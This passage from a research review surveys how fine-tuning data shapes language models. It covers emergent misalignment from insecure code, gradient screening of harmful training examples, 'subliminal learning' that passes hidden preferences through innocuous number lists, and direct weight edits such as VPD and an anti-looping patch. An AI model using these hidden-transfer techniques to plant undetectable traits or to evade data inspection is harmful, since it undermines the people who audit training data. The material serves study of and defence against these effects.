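A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 counts as 0.5 because it is half of the largest possible rise. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions but changed discrimination by 0.18. The misalignment rate has a correlation of 0.84 with the average size of the change, so it is a fair measure of how much a model changed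 overall but a poor indicator of which behaviours changed.

Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models (r = 0.67), while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and misalignment. However, the correlation in the first study comes mainly from models with more than 200 billion weights, and the largest model in the second has 70 billion. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination with only one seed.

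The least affected model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any dataset, possibly because most of its layers use a mechanism other than attention and the LoRA adapters did not modify that mechanism. If so, a forecast would have to account for which weights the update can change, as well as the data and the base model.

### Tracing harm to examples through gradients

Gradients depend on the base model, the prompt and the answer together, so they avoid the blind spot of distance. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, score a training example z by comparing its gradient g(z) with the gradients of known harmful answers a:

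score(z) = average of g(z)·g(a)

This score compares gradients in the same way as the neural tangent kernel, but uses compressed gradients from the last four blocks. A high score means a training step on z would also make the harmful answers more likely.

They applied it to Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 secure ones, using harmful answers unrelated to code. Given one example of each kind, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. So the link between insecure code and hostile answers is visible in the gradients, clearly in the Mistral model and faintly in the Qwen model. But these gradients came from models that insecure code had already made misaligned, and the harmful answers were the models' own, so the result is a way of finding a cause afterwards.

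Reddy and colleagues also tried to forecast the effect of training data before training on it. They scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against a collection of unsafe answers, using a small Qwen model that had not been trained on Tulu 3. They removed the 20% with the highest scores and trained three other models on the rest. The table shows how often each model complied with a harmful request under an attack that appends an optimised string of text.

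| Model | All data | Filtered by a model that reads the text | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Screening the text for unsafe content hardly helped, while using gradients identified damaging examples that did not look harmful. Many of the removed examples contained failed Python runs or simple arithmetic word problems, though nobody has shown that these features cause the damage. The method improves behaviour on average, but it does not predict what a model will do on a given prompt, and it needs examples of the harm in advance.

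Nadaf's results show how such a forecast can mislead. Nadaf computed the first training step on insecure code and measured how much it would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Across groups of questions, this measure had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change after up to 375 steps, mostly because the answers to some questions shift easily under any fine-tuning. By the same measure, the first step on harmless chat data favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the step on insecure code did. The ranking of the trained models also reversed the original finding. When they wrote their own answers, the insecure-code versions were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the security-course versions 4.5% to 8.0%.

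### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, the training data contains nothing related to the result, unlike insecure code, which at least contains something bad. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, used the same kind of number lists that Amjith and colleagues used later. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write the lists. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, then trained a copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student was never instructed to love owls, but it still came to favour them.

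The effect also occurred with computer code and written-out reasoning, and with teachers that acquired the preference through fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the trait in the data, but the models could not. The trait did not transfer when the teacher and the student started from different models.

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason for that failure, and a linear approximation gives the core of it. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ and the student's are θ₀. On the training prompts, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the table of sensitivities at θ₀. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its first step is

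step = η Jᵀ(JΔ)

and the overlap of that step with the teacher's update is

Δ·step = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's training step never points away from the teacher's update, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different table J′, and the overlap between its step and the teacher's update can be positive or negative.

A model with two weights shows how training on numbers can change a preference for owls. Suppose the model's output on number prompts is w₁ + w₂ and its preference for owls is w₂. The teacher's update adds 1 to w₂, which raises its number output by 1. When the student is trained to match that output, gradient descent adds 0.5 to each of its weights. Its preference for owls rises by 0.5, although it saw only numbers. A student whose number output is w₁ − w₂ would match the same numbers by adding 0.5 to w₁ and subtracting 0.5 from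 w₂, so its preference for owls would fall.

The argument applies to one small step and assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the usual teacher has only been given a different prompt. Moving towards the teacher's update as a whole also doesn't guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait.

### Transfer between models that started differently

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. They used small open models, mainly Pythia-160M, where they could vary the starting weights and the order of the original training data separately. The published versions that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to have the same ones, so they trained two versions themselves.

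They tried many combinations of training settings and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The first column of figures shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the second shows the median gain in probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (points) |
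|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so shared starting weights are not necessary. They still matter greatly in Pythia, where the typical gain fell from 35.3 points to 0.8 when the models shared nothing. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged their general ability to predict text. Cloud and colleagues seem right about why the effect is strong between copies of one model, but their argument seems wrong if it is read as ruling out transfer between other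 models.

Part of the signal was simply how frequent each number was. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then made artificial lists by drawing numbers at those frequencies, in no meaningful order. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier work on larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. An inspector could therefore sometimes notice that the frequencies are odd, but could not tell from a frequent 087 that the data was connected to owls.

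Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. In this setup, models with different starting weights did about as well as copies. This is weaker evidence of hidden transfer, because the list includes probabilities for animal names. Leaving those names out of the training greatly reduced the effect, and almost nothing then passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

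### What the numbers cannot tell a reader

The same number lists can have a large effect or almost none, depending on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that had been told to love cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when all its weights could change, and 87% of the time when it was trained with a rank-one adapter. More lists also strengthened the transfer, as did penalties that kept the weights small. Feng and colleagues suspect that limits like the adapter and the penalties favour simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats is a simple way to account for the numbers in the lists.

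Limits of this kind can have the opposite effect on emergent misalignment, which makes it hard to state a general rule. Soligo and colleagues kept harmful behaviour narrow by penalising changes in the model's outputs, so a precaution against one unexpected result may make the other more likely.

The distance measure of Li and colleagues would not help either. Teachers that love owls and teachers that love cats receive the same prompts for numbers, so the measure would give the same forecast for their students.

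Knowing what the teacher was told makes it possible to forecast what its students will learn. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's average activations, and added that shift to the original model. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the stronger the resulting preference, the more strongly students acquired it, with a correlation of 0.75. Students acquired no preference for the four animals where the shift had no effect. In Pythia, however, Tang and colleagues found that this relation vanished once they accounted for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal in the first place.

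Even knowing the teacher's instruction is not enough to predict what the student will learn. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how the data from each teacher changed a student's preference for 30 different traits. In 75.3% of cases, another trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, data from a teacher told to favour emerald could raise the student's preference for "green" more than for "emerald". The trait that gained most was often related to the teacher's, so the errors have a pattern. Steering with the teacher's activation shift predicted the gains across all teachers and traits with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81, depending on the kind of trait and the training method.

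Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the numbers might carry a meaning too faint for people to notice. For example, a teacher model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the transfer depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have blurred them and weakened it, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections inside the model carry much of the signal, in which case someone without the model could not find that part of the signal by reading the numbers, however carefully.

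The prospects are better with access to the model. When Hadley and Gultepe created the teacher's bias by steering its activations, the original model's average gradient on the number lists partly revealed the bias. The finished update can be even more informative, since Amjith and colleagues identified most of their students' hidden preferences from LoRA weights without seeing the training data. They also point out that earlier experiments used only teachers that liked the thing in question, so a student that names owls more often may have acquired a liking for owls or only become more likely to mention them.

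## Splitting weights into parts and writing changes by hand

Forecasts from training data help people choose what to train on, but changing a behaviour without training requires knowing which weights to alter. ROME can calculate the weight change for a single fact, and Chen and colleagues calculated rougher changes from written descriptions. Bushnaq and colleagues have a more ambitious goal. They want to split all of a model's weights into small parts with recognisable functions, so that an editor can rewrite one part.

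### Four requirements for the parts

Their method is called VPD, short for adversarial parameter decomposition (the V comes from the middle of "adversarial"). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts and a remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

For an activation vector x, each part adds (V·x)U to the matrix's output, so V is its read direction and U its write direction. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix similarly, but its directions have to be perpendicular, so it can't produce more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. VPD can produce more, which matters because models seem to represent more directions in a vector than the vector has numbers.

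Every matrix has infinitely many sums of this kind. VPD searches for one that meets four requirements:

1. The parts add up to the original weights. The remainder Δ makes this exact, and a penalty keeps Δ small.
2. Each input needs few parts. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token, and a penalty pushes these numbers down.
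3. The model can do without the rest, in any combination. VPD may multiply a part by any number between g and 1, so it can keep, halve or delete a part of importance 0. The output should barely change, as measured by KL divergence.
4. Each part is simple. Having rank one helps, but a rank-one part can still do two unrelated jobs, for example one when V·x is positive and another when it is negative. A further penalty on parts that many tokens need encourages VPD to separate such jobs.

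Two earlier methods, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced most of these ideas but were applied mainly to toy models. The stochastic method tested the third requirement with random removals, which can miss serious failures. Suppose on some input fifty parts each add 1 to an activation and fifty others each subtract 1. Deleting all hundred leaves the total unchanged, so they look unnecessary. Deleting a separate random fraction of each part typically changes the total by about 3. Deleting only the fifty that subtract changes it by 50, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

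VPD therefore searches for harmful combinations deliberately. It adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as possible, then trains the parts and their importances to withstand the damage. It also keeps some random removals. The search matters for editing because someone who rewrites one part needs to know that no other, hidden part is cancelling it out.

### The parts of a 67-million-weight model

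Bushnaq and colleagues tried VPD on a four-layer, 67-million-weight language model that they had trained themselves. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 had any effect. Processing a token required 205 of them on average.

Many parts have functions that people can identify. In one attention layer, a part of the key matrix responds to the word "it" and another to line breaks, while a part of the value matrix responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". The query and key parts in that layer are spread across several attention heads. One pair, active on nearly every token, makes the layer attend to recent tokens through several heads at once, so an editor looking for a single responsible head would find only some of the weights involved.

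The number of parts in use also seems to depend more on the model than on the settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD eight times as many parts, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 by that test's count. Transcoders, substitute networks trained to imitate MLP layers, used nearly all the units they were given. The steady count is an improvement on circuits, for which Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks, but it doesn't prove that separate runs find the same parts.

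The parts that VPD marks as needed do not reproduce the whole model. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text, and all the parts together, without the remainder, had a loss of 2.72. Keeping only the needed parts gave a loss between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached a loss in that range after 8% to 12% of its training, so the needed parts leave out much of what it learned later.

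The third requirement also holds only partly. The table shows how far an adversary could change the model's output by deleting supposedly unnecessary parts, given different numbers of search steps.

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model still gave that token a probability of about 44%. At 40.2, the probability would be less than one in 10¹⁷. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a determined search can exploit chance interference between parts that do almost nothing, but they think much more robustness than this is achievable. In practice, they want the combinations of parts that people actually change to be safe. This standard is reasonable for small edits,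 which are unlikely to hit the worst case by accident, but it doesn't guarantee that changing many parts is safe.

Their study of brackets shows that a set of parts can pass a weak test and fail a strict one. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, and deleting two MLP parts lowers this to 0.046. A set of 14 parts predicted correctly when all other parts were deleted, but failed completely when an adversary chose what to delete. For the shorter prompt "< u", a set selected with adversarial deletions contained 162 parts. An editor who relied on the 14 parts would leave most of the computation out of the explanation.

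### Making emoticons look surprised

To show that the parts can guide an edit, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every text emoticon with "o", so that ":" leads to the surprised face ":o". The colon has many other uses, so the edit had to depend on context. They found six parts in one MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one of the six, kept its read direction V and replaced its write direction U:

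W′ = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ

Here û is the direction that raises the model's score for "o", scaled to length one, and α sets the strength. Subtracting UVᵀ deletes the old part, and adding −αûVᵀ inserts the new one. The minus sign is needed because V·x happens to be negative on emoticons. If V·x is −2 and α is 3, the new part adds 6û to the residual stream.

This edit, like ROME's, is a rank-one change to an MLP output matrix. Unlike ROME, it didn't require calculating a read direction, because VPD had already found one that is almost inactive outside emoticons.

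For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on other text from the whole dataset. An adapter trained on 10 examples had milder side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but worse ones across the dataset. With 947 examples, the adapter did better on both measures.

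Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked" because they looked for a behaviour with a few parts dedicated to it. They also measured success by whether the model predicted "o" at tokens where the chosen part was active, so the test would miss any emoticon that relied on the other five parts. The LoRA examples came from the same list of tokens, so the decomposition helped the competing method too. Finding where the behaviour occurs may have been the decomposition's most useful contribution here.

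This was the first interpretable kind of edit they tried, and a better one might close the gap. There is one more layer between the edited matrix and the output, so a write direction chosen to avoid disturbing that layer might have fewer side effects. They also suggest training an adapter that can use only the directions of selected parts.

### A patch that stops endless loops

A language model can also write the changes. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, had GPT-6 Astra inspect and edit the weights of other networks without gradients. In one experiment, they asked it to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, better at mathematics. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on the 500 problems of MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

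Most of the gain came from letting the model finish its answers. Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it tends to repeat the same few lines until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that 93% of its answers hit this limit before the patch and 33% did afterwards.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs how GPT-6 Astra made the patch. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing one piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through Qwen and subtracted the average residual stream on the productive texts from the average on the looping ones. The result, scaled to length one, is a loop direction u. Each column w of an MLP output matrix writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, and u·w is the amount it writes along u. The patch changes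 selected columns to

w′ = w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, the column no longer writes anything along u. With α = 6, a column that used to write 2 along u writes −10, so it pushes the model away from looping. GPT-6 Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| A random direction | 12.5% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
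| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The final patch was the last of these. At 1,024 weights per column, 64 columns in each of two layers contain 131,072 weights.

Every edited column changes by a multiple of u, so the update to each matrix has rank one, ΔW = uvᵀ. For hidden-unit values h, the patch adds (v·h)u to the residual stream, so the amount added depends on the input. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the patch is a form of activation steering and not a new kind of weight editing. The equivalence is exact inside the edited layer, whereas Adila and colleagues needed approximations for whole MLP layers.

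### Several ways to fix the same fault

The search for the columns and their strengths took about eight hours. Barry replaced it with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which every condition is a linear inequality. It looks for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v·h ≤ −δ on tokens inside a loop

|v·h| ≤ ε on productive tokens

The first condition requires a push of at least δ away from looping, and the second allows a push of at most ε on ordinary reasoning. No v meets every condition, so the program allows some violations but penalizes them. Solving it takes about a minute. The resulting edit changed eight columns per layer and about an eighth as many weights as the original patch. It scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for the original patch in the same test. When Barry also replaced the handwritten texts with a simple repetition detector,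 the score was 47.8%.

That is fairly close to a rule for writing an update, because no step requires a language model to make a judgement. But the rule starts from activations recorded when the model loops and when it does not, and it uses the choice of layers from GPT-6 Astra. It also works only if somebody can label the behaviour token by token and a direction controls that behaviour.

Gradient descent can fix the loops too. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers. After at most nine minutes of training, the score on MATH-500, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens, rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. The edits are mostly in the first three layers, where they act like constant vectors added to the residual stream. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model worked as well as an edit confined to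 those channels.

At the full limit of 32,768 tokens, GPT-6 Astra's patch scored 52.1%, against about 46% for Syed's full-strength edits. A half-strength version of the trained edit scored 46.7% alone and 62.2% when combined with the patch. If the gains over the original 7.9% had added up, the combination would have scored about 91%. The combined gain was smaller because the two updates largely repair the same fault, even though they change different layers. Someone who compared only the weight differences might have thought the changes were unrelated.

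### What the patch does not add

There is some dispute over how impressive the patch is. Takehi and colleagues describe GPT-6 Astra as reading and writing weights "natively". Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Astra fixed Qwen by writing Python programs, whereas in other experiments in the same report it looked at raw numbers. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have followed the same recipe. Both objections seem right about the method, but an update designed without gradients did improve the model.

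More importantly, the patch to Qwen only removed an obstacle to using an ability the model already had. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test in which the unedited Qwen model scored 44% to 52% with its thinking mode switched off. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, GPT-6 Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

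The procedure's reliability is also unclear. Maier notes that each computing budget was tried only once and that more computing did not always help. With 50 runs of the model on batches of text, GPT-6 Astra produced the patch that scored 48.1%. With 25 runs, its edit scored only 14.1%, and did worse on a test of following instructions than an edit made with 10 runs.

Reading a behaviour from the weights went less well than repairing the loops. When Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find the sycophantic model using weights alone, it failed all four times. Once it had access to attention patterns on texts of its choice, it chose correctly in all three pairs, but guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

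### Written and trained changes on the same tasks

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly compared this patch with ordinary fine-tuning in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*. They used two kinds of spatial question. In the reference-frame task, the model reads the map coordinates of a landmark and of an observer facing, say, west, and has to say whether the landmark is ahead of the observer, behind, to the left or to the right. In StepGame, it has to combine statements such as "T is north east of W" to work out how two other points are related. They checked for side effects with two further tasks, which ask which of two points or products is closer to a third.

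| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Reference frame | StepGame | Distance on a map | Distance between products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 25% | 19% | 50% | 50% |
| Original | 0.0% | 19.2% | 10% | 13% |
| Patched | 22.1% | 33.7% | 94% | 92% |
| Original, thinking off, told to reason in its answer | 29.7% | 25.5% | 96% | 90% |
| Patched, with a rank-one LoRA adapter | 100% | 98.8% | 0–2% | 0–2% |

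The patch improved every score. When Yang and colleagues randomly shuffled the weight changes within each matrix, keeping their sizes, the scores fell back to roughly those of the original model, so the arrangement of the changes mattered. But the rise from 0.0% to 22.1% on the reference-frame task seems to come from the patched model finishing its answers. The original model hit the token limit on at least 126 of the 128 questions, while the patched one hit it on about 3 and did no better than someone who always gave the same answer. The patched model did beat that baseline on StepGame, so the patch released some real ability there.

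The fourth row supports the same explanation. With thinking switched off and an instruction to reason in the visible answer, the original model stopped looping and did about as well as the patched model on the distance questions.

Five attempts to improve on the patch with further edits failed. GPT-6 Astra designed one of them, which changed 85,519 weights in four matrices. With this edit, the model answered 31 reference-frame questions and 65 StepGame questions correctly, compared with 34 and 69 for the patch alone with the same random seed, and 26 and 67 for a random change of matching size. In another attempt, Yang and colleagues wrote eight neurons into an MLP layer to supply the rule that links an observer's heading to the other directions. The accuracy of statements of that rule rose from 26.7% to 65.3% in a test on held-out reasoning, but improving this step did not improve results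 on both tasks. In a small trial, the edit gained three reference-frame questions out of 32 and lost four StepGame questions out of 40.

Training a rank-one adapter achieved what the edits could not. The adapter had 676,416 trainable numbers, about 0.09% of the model, and learned from worked solutions to both kinds of spatial question. A larger adapter trained on the answers alone got only 23.7% of the reference-frame questions and 12.2% of the StepGame questions right. Another control adapter, trained on solutions that always ended in a wrong answer chosen by a fixed rule, got every question wrong and nearly always gave the answer that the rule would choose.

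With the trained adapters, the model applied the StepGame procedure to questions where it made no sense. When asked which of two points was closer, it converted the points into offsets and answered with a direction such as "upper-right". It did the same when the question was about the prices and weights of products, although with the rank-one adapter it usually got stuck repeating the last steps on those questions. The adapters may have changed which task the model treats a question as, probably without erasing its ability to compare distances.

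The adapters also learned less general skills than their near-perfect scores suggest. An adapter trained without certain sentence patterns got 82% of StepGame questions with those patterns right, but one trained only on difficulty levels 1 to 5 got 42% right on levels 6 to 10. Accuracy was between 33% and 50% on combinations of heading and answer that were missing from the training data. In one case, the model correctly wrote that south is to the right of an observer facing east, then concluded that a landmark to the south was behind the observer.

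The comparison puts training at a slight disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues included no distance questions in the training data. An earlier adapter trained only on the reference-frame task had collapsed on StepGame in the same way, with 12 correct answers out of 200, and mixing StepGame into the training data fixed this. Adding distance questions might well prevent the collapse on those questions too, but someone would have to think of including them.

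### Models built to be easier to edit

One could also train models whose weights are easier to understand from the start. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights were zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. For simple tasks, they found small circuits that a person could follow from end to end.

One such task is to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Someone who wanted to change this behaviour would have only a few connections to consider and wouldn't need to run a method like VPD first.

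At a given size, a model with more weights set to zero is easier to interpret but predicts text less well. Larger models improve that trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need far more computing than ordinary ones of similar ability. Training them does little to help interpret models that already exist, such as Qwen3.5-0.8B, although Gao and colleagues had some early success using sparse models to explain ordinary ones.
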